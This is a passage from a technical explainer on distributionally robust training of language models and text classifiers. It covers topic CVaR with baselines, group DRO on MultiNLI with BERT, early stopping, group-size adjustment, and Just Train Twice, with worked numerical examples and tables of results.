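Under ERM, this subtraction would not change which model is optimal. The topic proportions are fixed, so the average entropy is a constant, and minimising log loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence. In DRO, the topic weights depend on the losses, so the subtraction can change the optimal model. Suppose a model has a loss of 61 on news, whose entropy is 60, and a loss of 38 on reviews, whose entropy is 30. News is the worst topic on raw log loss, although the model can improve by at most 1 there. Reviews are the worst topic on the baselined loss, which is 8 for reviews and 1 for news. In the six-sentence world, baselining leads to an even split between news and reviews, with an extra loss of log 2 on each.

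Nobody knows the true entropy of a topic, so Oren and colleagues estimated it by fitting a bigram model to each topic and taking its average loss. Bigram models are crude and overestimate the entropy. Overestimating it by the same amount for every topic does no harm, since subtracting the same constant from all the losses doesn't change their order, but unequal errors can. Suppose the true entropy is 60 for news and 30 for reviews, and the bigram estimates are 85 and 40. A model with losses of 70 on news and 35 on reviews then has baselined losses of −15 and −5. Training would concentrate on reviews, though the model is really 10 above the minimum on news and 5 above it on reviews.

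*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), a method for choosing the mixture of pretraining data, replaced the bigram model with a reference model of the same size and architecture as the model being trained, so that their losses would be on a similar scale. Using the trained model's raw loss alone did not produce the same gains.

Better estimates can't fully settle the choice of baseline. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) studied a general form of the problem in which the developer chooses a constant for each distribution in advance and subtracts it from the loss. They proved that any local minimum of the average loss on a fixed mixture is also a local minimum of this DRO problem for some set of constants. Conversely, every local minimum of the DRO problem is a point where the average loss on some mixture has zero gradient. Choosing the constants therefore also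 sets how much each kind of text counts. Equal constants, which amount to raw log loss, make DRO optimise for the hardest distribution, even if it is hard only because of poor data collection.

Słowik and Bottou suggest using the best loss that the developer's type of model can reach on each distribution separately. They add that DRO is pointless if those losses are unacceptable, since a single model for all the distributions cannot beat them.

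### One training update

Before training, Oren and colleagues clustered the sentences using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. LDA assigns every word of a sentence to a topic, and the sentence goes to the topic with the highest total probability. They used ten topics because this gave stable clusters of sentences with similar meanings. The topic labels only affect the weights in training and are not given to the language model.

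They could not use the dual formula for CVaR with its single cut-off $\eta$, because it needs the exact average loss of each topic and a small batch provides only a noisy estimate. If a topic's true average is at the cut-off, its excess should be zero. But if half its sentences have losses 10 above the cut-off and half have losses 10 below, averaging the positive excesses sentence by sentence gives 5.

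They therefore treated training as a game between the model and an opponent who picks the topic weights. The program keeps an estimate of each topic's share and a running average of its loss. At each step it sorts the topics by running loss, highest first, and gives each one the most weight the cap allows, which is the topic's share divided by α, until the weights add up to 1. It then multiplies each sentence's update by its topic's worst-case weight divided by the topic's share.

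Take three topics with shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and running losses of 40, 30 and 60, with α = 0.2. (The paper's own example gives the middle topic a share of 0.8, so that its shares add up to 1.1.)

| Topic | Share | Running loss | Largest weight allowed | Worst-case weight | Multiplier for its sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 30 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
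| C | 0.1 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Topic C has the highest loss and gets its maximum weight of 0.5. Topic A has the next highest loss and could get up to 1.0, but only 0.5 is left, so topic B gets nothing. The average loss under these weights is 50, compared with 35 under the training proportions. Sentences from topic C count five times as much as under ERM, and the 70% of sentences from topic B have no effect on this update.

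If these are raw log losses, subtracting baselines can reverse the result. Suppose the bigram estimates are 35, 10 and 57. Subtracting them leaves losses of 5, 20 and 3, so topic B now has the highest loss. Its maximum weight is above 1, so it takes all the weight, and its sentences have a multiplier of 1.4.

The greedy assignment can also change abruptly. If topic A's running loss in the table falls from 40 to 29, it drops below topic B and its multiplier goes from 2.5 to 0. Oren and colleagues found that training could be unstable when α was small, and made three changes:

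- They never set α below 0.2, even when reviews made up a smaller share of the training text, because large multipliers made the updates unstable.
- They gave every sentence a multiplier of at least 0.1, so topic B would still have some influence in the example.
- They computed the running losses as moving averages that favour recent batches, so that high losses from early in training would not count for long.

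With these changes, the models reliably reached similar validation losses. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), a team that included three of the same researchers, reported in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the algorithm had no proof of convergence and was unstable in some settings. They replaced the greedy assignment with a rule that adjusts the weights slightly at each step, and most later work on groups uses that rule.

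### Reviews mixed with newswire

The newswire came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, which has about 0.8 billion words of English. According to *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014), its sentences are in random order. Oren and colleagues used one fixed vocabulary for all models, made from the 10,000 most frequent words of each corpus, and replaced names of people and places with tags. Because of these choices, their perplexities can be compared with each other but not with those in other papers.

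In their mixtures, α* is the share of the training text that comes from Yelp. Every mixture contains the same 500,000 Yelp sentences plus $500{,}000\,(1-\alpha^*)/\alpha^*$ news sentences, which is about 214,000 at α* = 0.7, 750,000 at 0.4 and 4.5 million at 0.1. They tested on other Yelp sentences. Since the training reviews never change, a model that is robust to the added news should do equally well on every mixture.

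With no news in the training data, ERM and topic CVaR performed the same by definition, because α was set equal to α*, and at α = 1 no topic can gain weight. A little news helped, with perplexity on reviews improving as α* fell from 1 to 0.7. Below 0.4, ERM got much worse, by up to 10 points of perplexity, and stopping training when the model did best on held-out Yelp text barely helped. Topic CVaR did almost as well as ERM when α* was large and far better when it was small. On the mixture with 10% Yelp, it lowered perplexity by 5.5 points, from 43 to about 37.5. This reversed half of the increase caused by the news, but the model was still clearly worse on reviews than one trained on reviews alone.

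To see whether better groups would help, Oren and colleagues trained an oracle model with early stopping, using the two true sources, Yelp and newswire, as its topics. Topic CVaR performed almost as well, so the ten automatic topics separated reviews from news well enough for this purpose. The rest of the gap to 32 must come mostly from something other than the clustering.

One likely reason is the minimum value of α. At 10% Yelp, they trained with α = 0.2, so the worst case could raise the share of reviews to at most 50%. A test set of only Yelp reviews lies outside that uncertainty set, so the DRO bound on the test loss did not apply to their best-known result, and the improvement is purely empirical. The improvement also did not depend on knowing the true share of Yelp, since 0.2 was the lowest value they used.

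The improvement came from typical review sentences about food and service, such as "huge servings, so plenty for leftovers", to which topic CVaR gave higher probabilities than ERM did. ERM was better on review sentences that read more like news, which were about an accident, an old address or a location.

With topics but no baseline, the model did worse than full topic CVaR as the share of Yelp fell, because it concentrated on the newswire. It still did not fail as badly as sentence CVaR. Topics thus made the method usable, and the baseline accounted for part of the gain at small α*.

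### Hotel reviews

Oren and colleagues also tested the same models on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. The reviews came from a dataset that Marcheggiani, Täckström and colleagues (2014) released in *Hierarchical multi-label conditional random fields for aspect-oriented opinion mining* for research on extracting opinions from text. Hotel reviews resemble restaurant reviews in often mentioning service, but they say more about rooms and locations and less about food, so no re-weighting of Yelp and newswire matches them exactly.

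ERM's perplexity on the hotel reviews rose quickly as the share of Yelp fell from 0.7 to 0.1. Topic CVaR reduced the perplexity by 4 points, nearly as much as on Yelp. The DRO bound doesn't cover this case either. A plausible explanation for the improvement is that the hotel reviews were much closer to Yelp than to news, so a model trained with more weight on Yelp predicted them better. The same weighting could hurt on unseen text that is closer to news, such as court reports, but Oren and colleagues did not test such text.

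### What topic CVaR costs

A developer cannot know the right α without knowing the test text. Oren and colleagues found that a wrong choice raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points, depending on the mixture. Always using the cautious value of 0.2 beat ERM when there was little Yelp text in training. When all the training text came from Yelp, so there was nothing to protect against, it raised perplexity by 2 points. At 10% Yelp, every value of α they tried beat ERM, and perplexity rose in proportion to the error in α.

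These figures all come from review text, so they don't show how much worse topic CVaR does on news or on the original mixture of news and reviews. For newswire, Oren and colleagues plotted the losses of individual sentences, and ERM did better on the common ones. We should expect topic CVaR to do somewhat worse there, as with Model B in the example of news and reviews above, but the paper gives no overall figure for the difference.

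The method needs no human labels. Before training, it needs one run of LDA and a bigram model for each topic, which take little compute compared with training a Transformer. A larger drawback is that the program processes many sentences that have little or no effect on the model. Xie and colleagues note that training on the same number of useful sentences requires larger batches, perhaps twice as large. The developer has to choose α, the number of topics, the minimum multiplier, and how quickly old batches lose weight in the running losses.

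### How far the results extend

The experiments show that the mechanism works in a demanding case, where one source dominates the training data and the test consists of the rare one. But the two sources are very different, which makes them easy for LDA to separate. A web corpus contains thousands of overlapping sources, and ten topics may not separate the ones that matter to a particular user.

Another limit is the length of the texts. These models read one sentence at a time, so they had only a few words from which to infer whether the text was a review or news. A model that reads a whole document can identify it as a review early on and predict the rest accordingly. The ideal model's penalty of 2.3 is 0.23 per word over a ten-word sentence but 0.0023 per word over a 1,000-word document, which would raise a perplexity of 32 by less than 0.1. The penalty from limited capacity remains in long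 documents, but a rise in perplexity from 32 to 43 may overstate the problem for today's models, which are far larger and read far more context.

The newswire is from 2011. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) argue that it is a poor measure of language modelling, because news changes over time and models do worse on it as their training data become more recent. This matters less where the newswire is only unwanted training text, but it means the experiments did not test one of the most common kinds of shift, in which a model trained on old text has to handle new text.

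Oren and colleagues also compared topic CVaR only with ERM and variants of their own method, not with ordinary training on equal amounts of text from each topic. In the six-sentence world, training on equal amounts of news and reviews would give exactly the same solution as topic CVaR. The results therefore show that giving more weight to rare topics helps, but not how much of the gain requires a worst-case objective.

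Results for language models do not automatically carry over to classifiers. Sagawa and colleagues point out that trade-offs between losses on different groups arise naturally in generative modelling. A large classifier, however, can reach almost zero loss on every training example, which leaves DRO nothing to re-weight. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) tried topic-based DRO on two toxicity classifiers, and its worst-group accuracy was lower than that of ERM.

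## Group DRO for pretrained text classifiers, 2019 onwards

After Google released BERT, a pretrained Transformer, in 2018, developers commonly built text classifiers by taking a network trained on a large body of unlabelled text and training it further on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Such a network is large enough to fit every labelled example. Sagawa and colleagues studied group DRO in this setting and found that, on their text task, it beat ERM only when they stopped training before the model fitted the training data perfectly.

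### Negation words in MultiNLI

The task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in MultiNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, and negation words are unusually common in the contradictions. According to *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs.

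A classifier can exploit the spurious correlation between negation words and the contradiction label without comparing the two sentences. It would then fail on a pair such as "Every seat sold out before noon" and "No seats were left that afternoon", where the hypothesis contains "no" but follows from the premise.

Sagawa and colleagues combined the three MultiNLI labels with the presence or absence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis, which gives six groups. The smallest, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. A classifier that got this whole group wrong would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. The official leaderboard does not show accuracy by group, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

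A short program can assign these groups from the existing labels and a search for negation words, but someone has to know beforehand that negation is the shortcut to guard against. The classifier does not take the group as an input, so nobody needs to know it at test time.

### The worst mixture is a single group

Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the model's average loss on group $g$, and $q_g$ for the share of that group in the test data. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the $m$ groups, and the worst case over it is

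$$\max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta).$$

As in the news and reviews example, the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so comparing the six groups' losses replaces a search over infinitely many mixtures.

Topic CVaR limits how much more common a topic can become, but group DRO has no such limit. The smallest MultiNLI group could make up the whole test set, 136 times its share of the training data. Group DRO does assume that examples within each group follow the same distribution as in training. It also does not protect against shortcuts unrelated to the groups. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT tends to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, and the negation groups do not separate the pairs where this gives the wrong label.

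### One step of the algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues adjust the group weights gradually, unlike the greedy rule used for topic CVaR. In the form that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out, each step has four parts:

1. Draw one of the $m$ groups at random with equal chances, then draw an example from that group and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. This is the exponentiated-gradient step.
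3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with the gradient of the loss on that example, multiplied by the new $q_g$.

Developers usually run group DRO on batches instead of single examples. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, describes this version. The algorithm averages each group's losses within the batch, updates the group weights from these averages, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of the averages.

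Suppose there are three groups with losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 1.5, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.1. The first update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.05}$, $e^{0.02}$ and $e^{0.15}$, which are 1.051, 1.020 and 1.162, and then rescales them. If the losses did not change, the weights would develop as follows:

| Group | Loss | Start | After 1 update | After 10 updates | After 50 updates |
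|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.325 | 0.224 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.316 | 0.166 | 0.001 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.359 | 0.610 | 0.992 |

In real training, the growing weight on group C lowers C's loss, so the weight stops growing. Suppose C's loss drops to 0.4 after ten updates, just below A's. C's weight stays at 0.61 on the next update, while a greedy rule without a cap would move all the weight from C to A at once.

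Sampling groups with equal probability matters in a dataset like MultiNLI. A batch of 32 examples drawn at random from the data would contain none from the smallest group 79% of the time, leaving no loss with which to update that group's weight. With equal group probabilities, the batch contains about five examples from that group on average.

The greedy rule's disadvantage may come partly from its implementation. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reported better results with the gradual rule, but *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) points out that the greedy code averaged the losses within each group first, which gave examples from large groups too little weight. The 2021 paper corrects this by weighting each example directly.

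### Convergence and run time

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the lowest achievable worst-group loss. After $T$ steps, the expected gap for the average of all the models along the way is at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}},$$

where the three constants are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. Four times as many steps halve the bound. Doubling the number of groups requires a little more than four times as many steps for the same bound, so long lists of groups are expensive in theory. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) derives the same guarantee from a game between two players, one adjusting the model and the other the weights, and develops near-optimal alternatives.

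The proof does not cover BERT, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. The algorithm still ran stably on the networks that Sagawa and colleagues tried. Run time rose by less than 5% for the same number of passes through the data, because computing the losses and gradients takes far longer than updating the few group weights.

### What happens when the model fits everything

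If the average training loss is $\varepsilon$ and a group makes up a share $p_g$ of the data, that group's average loss can be at most $\varepsilon/p_g$, since losses are never negative. For the smallest MultiNLI group, this limit is $136\varepsilon$, so a model with an average loss of 0.0001 has a worst-group loss of at most 0.014. As the average loss goes to zero, so does the worst-group loss, and a model with zero average training loss therefore minimises both the ERM and group DRO objectives.

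Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI for either 20 epochs or 3. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Average, training set | Worst group, training set | Average, test set | Worst group, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 20 epochs | 99.9 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, 20 epochs | 99.3 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| ERM, 3 epochs | 91.5 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, 3 epochs | 86.1 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

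After 20 epochs, both methods had near-perfect training accuracy on every group but did badly on the worst group in testing. The models failed to generalise, which group DRO does not control because it minimises the worst-group loss on the training examples.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study of image data and simulations, offers one explanation for the failure. Large models tend towards solutions that require memorising few examples. On MultiNLI, this would mean learning "negation means contradiction" and memorising the 1,521 exceptions and others like them. The model would then make no training errors, but memorising those exceptions would not help it classify new ones.

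Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, ERM and every method that re-weights examples end at exactly the same model. For example, a linear model with three parameters, starting at zero, might be trained on two examples: the input (1, 0, 0) with target 2, and the input (0, 1, 1) with target 4. Many parameter settings fit both examples, including (2, 4, 0) and (2, 2, 2). Under squared loss, each update adds a multiple of one input or the other, so the second and third parameters stay equal. The only fitting setting that training can reach is therefore (2, 2, 2), and the weights on the examples affect only the path to it.

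Zhai and colleagues extended this argument to very wide neural networks with squared loss. For linear classifiers with log loss, they showed that training approaches the same decision boundary however the training examples are weighted. They also proved that a penalty on large parameters (an L2 penalty) makes little difference unless it is strong enough to visibly worsen the fit to the training data. Their theorems assume training without early stopping, and BERT is neither linear nor close to infinitely wide.

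Sagawa and colleagues report at least one exception to the pattern. On a set of bird photographs, group DRO reached 100% training accuracy on every group, yet still had higher worst-group test accuracy than ERM (76.9% against 60.0%). When a model can fit the training data perfectly, ERM and DRO have the same optimal solutions, but they can still reach different ones.

### Early stopping

For BERT on MultiNLI, stopping after 3 epochs raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, but ERM's only from 65.7% to 66.0%. Early stopping keeps the model from fitting all the training data, so it has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others, and the training objective determines which. ERM reached a better training average but only 78.6% on its worst training group, while DRO gave up some average accuracy to do better on its worst group. Early stopping also shrank DRO's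 gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group from 33 points to 6. DRO's average test accuracy was 1.4 points lower than ERM's.

A strong L2 penalty had a similar effect on image classifiers, but not on BERT. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than without a penalty.

### Adjusting for group size

Small groups usually have larger gaps between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding a term to each group's loss that depends on its number of training examples $n_g$:

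$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Group adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n}$ to the training loss of a group with $n$ examples, where the developer chooses the constant $C$. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.026 for a group of 1,521 examples and 0.004 for one of 62,500. If the small group has a training loss of 0.10 and the large one 0.11, plain group DRO concentrates on the large group. The adjusted losses are 0.126 and 0.114, so training with the adjustment concentrates on the small group instead. Under ERM, the adjustment would only add a constant to the average loss, so it would not affect training.

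On the bird photographs, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On photographs of celebrities, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. Setting $C$ too large helped small groups at the expense of large ones. Sagawa and colleagues did not test the adjustment on MultiNLI, so their results do not show whether it helps with text.

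### Group DRO against upweighting

A simpler remedy is to upweight rare groups by a fixed factor, which Sagawa and colleagues did by sampling every group equally often. They tuned all three methods on the validation set and kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy there:

| Method on MultiNLI | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| Upweighting | 81.2 | 64.8 |
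| Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Upweighting did worse than ERM on both measures, apparently because training overemphasised the rare group at the cost of the others. The stated uncertainty of about 1.5 points in worst-group accuracy reflects only the limited number of test examples, not differences between training runs. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects newer MultiNLI results, in which worst-group accuracy was 66.8% for ERM, 76.0% for group DRO and 72.3% for a resampling method. Group DRO again beat ERM, but this time so did balancing, and on some other benchmarks simple balancing does as well as DRO or better.

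In the same comparison, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points and barely increased run time. The developer needs group labels for the training set, and also for the validation set to choose the stopping point. The validation set here held only about 600 examples of the smallest group. The settings to tune are the step size $\eta_q$, the number of epochs and, if used, $C$ and the L2 penalty.

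### Can fixed weights do the same job?

If the losses are convex, the DRO solution is always a minimiser of the weighted loss for some fixed group weights. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and its losses on two groups are $\theta^2$ and $4(\theta - 1)^2$. The DRO solution is $\theta = 2/3$, where both losses are 0.44. Minimising the weighted loss with weights of 2/3 on the first group and 1/3 on the second gives the same solution. With equal weights, the minimum is at $\theta = 0.8$ and the worst-group loss is 0.64.

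Sagawa and colleagues proved the general result by treating training as a game between the model and an opponent who picks the mixture. In the convex case, with suitable limits on the model and the uncertainty set, the game has an equilibrium. The opponent's mixture at equilibrium supplies the weights, and the DRO model minimises the weighted loss. However, the developer has to solve a DRO problem anyway to find these weights.

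The result fails for non-convex losses, and their counterexample has the same structure as a choice between three models:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. DRO chooses the third model because it has the lowest worst-group loss. With a weight of $w$ on group 1, the weighted losses are $1 - w$, $w$ and 0.6. The smaller of the first two is never above 0.5, so minimising the weighted loss never selects the third model, whatever the value of $w$. If the loss were convex, a model halfway between the first two would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each group.

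This explains how DRO could beat every fixed weighting on a neural network, but does not show that it did so on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tried only one set of weights there, and another might have come closer to DRO's 77.7%.

### Choosing the groups

A classifier does not necessarily rely on a correlation in its data. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model suggest possible shortcuts in MultiNLI as small programs, such as a check for negation in the hypothesis. Ten remained after statistical filtering. They had a language model edit sentences to remove each cue while preserving the relationship between premise and hypothesis, and measured how each classifier's predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa relied on six, and ignored three cues for contradiction that BERT used. One pattern, which combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no"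 in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10 but affected neither model. Groups that suit one model may therefore target shortcuts that another doesn't use.

Group DRO can still help when the groups are imperfect. In an experiment with celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the true attribute, gender, with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, giving 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

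A missing group is a more serious problem. Park and colleagues trained on digits whose colour was spuriously correlated with the label. With every group present, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of about 71% to 73% at every correlation strength except the most extreme. When they removed one group from training entirely, worst-group accuracy fell to 44%, compared with 10% for ERM.

### Fine-tuning larger language models

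In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models to label each sentence in messages between patients and clinicians and extract the supporting words. The groups were nine kinds of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. Standard group DRO made the three smaller models worse than ordinary fine-tuning did, by an average of 1.9 F1 points on the main label. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds.

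Fodeh and colleagues blame several problems on the exponentiated-gradient step in standard group DRO. Small batches contain few examples of some groups, so the weights react to noise. Even easy groups keep some weight, and because the weights must add up to 1, raising one group's weight means lowering others'. Their alternative, STaR-DRO, tracks a moving average of each group's loss and raises the weight of persistently hard groups without lowering that of easy ones. Its average label F1 was 1.1 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than that of standard group DRO.

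Unlike the L2 penalties on BERT, stronger regularisation helped all nine groups tested and narrowed the range of group losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. The training set had only 1,268 sentences, and the results come from one clinical task.

### Demographic groups and stereotypes

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, used DRO to reduce stereotypes in BERT and three similar models. They fine-tuned the models on HolisticBias, a collection of template sentences that mention demographic descriptors, by having them predict a hidden word for the person in each sentence, such as "dads". The DRO groups were types of demographic trait. The main training set had 53,215 sentences about gender, 40,737 about race and 63,124 about religion.

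Their method, RobustDebias, does not use these groups directly. A small additional network, an autoencoder, compresses the model's internal representation of each sentence and sorts the sentences into six hidden groups. Gandhi and colleagues trained the autoencoder with more weight on sentences about the rarer demographic types. The main model then trains on the six largest losses within a hidden group.

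They measured the effect with StereoSet, a test that offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a nonsensical way to complete a text. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal.

| Model | ERM | Group DRO | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2 | 59.8 | 52.3 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 58.6 | 54.9 |
| DistilBERT | 59.2 | 58.8 | 53.8 |
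| ALBERT | 62.4 | 60.6 | 55.9 |

Standard group DRO with the demographic types as groups helped RoBERTa a good deal, two other models a little, and BERT not at all. RobustDebias had the best score for all four. Models trained with it also ranked meaningful completions above nonsense slightly more often than ERM models did, by up to 2 points. When Gandhi and colleagues added 529,581 sentences on body type, age and ability, BERT's stereotype score rose to 63.9 under ERM and 56.5 under RobustDebias.

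Results on other tests were more mixed. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of paired stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and 50 is again the ideal score. RobustDebias brought BERT's score for race to 56.7, compared with 62.4 for ERM, but the four rival debiasing methods all came closer to 50. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that these tests may not capture bias fully, and that they treat gender as binary. They also describe the training inconsistently, as a single run in one place and as an average over five random seeds in another, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

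RobustDebias needs no word lists for particular stereotypes, but it needs every training sentence labelled by demographic type, labels that HolisticBias includes but ordinary text lacks. RobustDebias also requires training a second network and setting the number of hidden groups, the number of losses to keep and the balance between the autoencoder's two objectives.

It is unclear why the method reduces stereotypes. Its demographic types are broad categories such as gender and religion, not women and men or Muslims and Christians. A model with the same loss on sentences about gender and sentences about religion could still prefer "his" to "her" after "the doctor presented". The DRO guarantee doesn't explain the reduction either, because StereoSet's sentences are not a mixture of the training groups.

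## Training on the hardest examples when groups are unknown, 2020 onwards

Group DRO protects only the groups that a developer has thought of and labelled. Labelling is expensive. In CivilComments, the set of online comments in the WILDS benchmark, for example, annotators have to mark every demographic identity that a comment mentions. From 2020, researchers developed methods that choose which examples to emphasise without such labels. Some use the model's losses, because groups that the model handles badly tend to have high losses. Others sort the examples into clusters and treat each cluster as a group.

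### The highest losses in each batch

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, computed CVaR on each small batch instead of the whole training set. The training program draws $n$ examples and updates the model on the $\alpha n$ with the highest losses. Around the same time, Kawaguchi and Lu proposed top-k training, essentially the same method, which keeps the $k$ highest losses in each batch. A batch of 32 with $k = 8$ corresponds to $\alpha = 0.25$.

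A small batch understates the worst case on average. The ten sentences in the earlier CVaR example had losses of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 6 and 9, and a CVaR of 7.5 at α = 0.2. If the program draws five of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the highest loss, the average result is 6.1, because about a third of such batches contain neither of the two hardest sentences. With batches of ten, keeping the two highest losses gives an average of 6.6. A batch of one gives the mean, 2.8, so training with it is ERM.

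Levy and colleagues proved that this gap is at most proportional to $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss, so a smaller α calls for larger batches. For convex losses, the number of gradients needed to reach a given accuracy does not depend on training set size. Their tests used linear classifiers on digits and photographs, not text. The bias was negligible even with batches of ten, and training took 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use the full training set at each step. They also built an unbiased estimator, but its extra noise made it worse in practice.

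The method makes the same assumption about the test data as ordinary CVaR. It adds one setting and almost no computation, though many of the losses it computes go unused. Recent work on language models uses CVaR differently. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to rewards in reinforcement learning, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) optimises the average reward over the worst fraction of a model's responses to each prompt. This guards against bad responses to a given prompt but does not address a change in the prompts themselves.

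### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, chose the hard examples once and kept them fixed. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier with ERM for a limited time $T$.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
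4. Train a new classifier on this set with ERM.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments belong to a rare group, and the first classifier misclassifies 40 of those and 19 of the other 950. With $\lambda = 6$, the new training set has 250 comments from the rare group and 1,045 others, so the group's share rises from 5% to 19%. The first classifier's training has to stop early, because a classifier that fitted every example would leave the error set empty.

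Liu and colleagues compared JTT with other methods on CivilComments and on MultiNLI with the negation groups described earlier. The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Group labels in training | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 82.4 / 67.9 | 92.6 / 57.4 |
| Mini-batch CVaR | No | 82.0 / 68.0 | 92.5 / 60.5 |
| JTT | No | 78.6 / 72.6 | 91.1 / 69.3 |
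| Group DRO | Yes | 81.4 / 77.7 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

On CivilComments, JTT almost matched group DRO and lost less average accuracy. The comparison slightly favours JTT because group DRO cannot handle the 16 overlapping test groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four coarser groups. They also note that balancing toxic and harmless comments does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. On MultiNLI, JTT closed about half of the gap to group DRO but lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points.

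The error set explains much of the difference between the two tasks. On CivilComments, the error set contained 97% of the worst group, which made up 7.8% of the error set and 0.9% of the training data. On MultiNLI, it contained 67% of the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, which made up 2.2% of the error set and 1.0% of the training data. These figures imply that the error set covered about 11% of the training data on CivilComments and 30% on MultiNLI. Most of the extra weight on MultiNLI therefore went to other groups, although the error set included few contradictions with negation words, which the shortcut labels correctly.

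CVaR also emphasises high losses, yet it barely beat ERM. One difference is that CVaR reselects its hardest examples at every step, while JTT keeps a fixed set. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the examples CVaR selected fell steadily during training. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set on a dataset of bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs and 77.1% with updates every 10. They have no theory of why a fixed set works better.

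JTT still needs a validation set with group labels, so the developer has to know which groups matter. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the bird photographs and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the celebrity photographs. The validation set can be small, since a tenth of the usual data worked equally well on both image datasets. JTT also requires training two models and tuning $T$ and $\lambda$.

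### Wrong labels in the worst case

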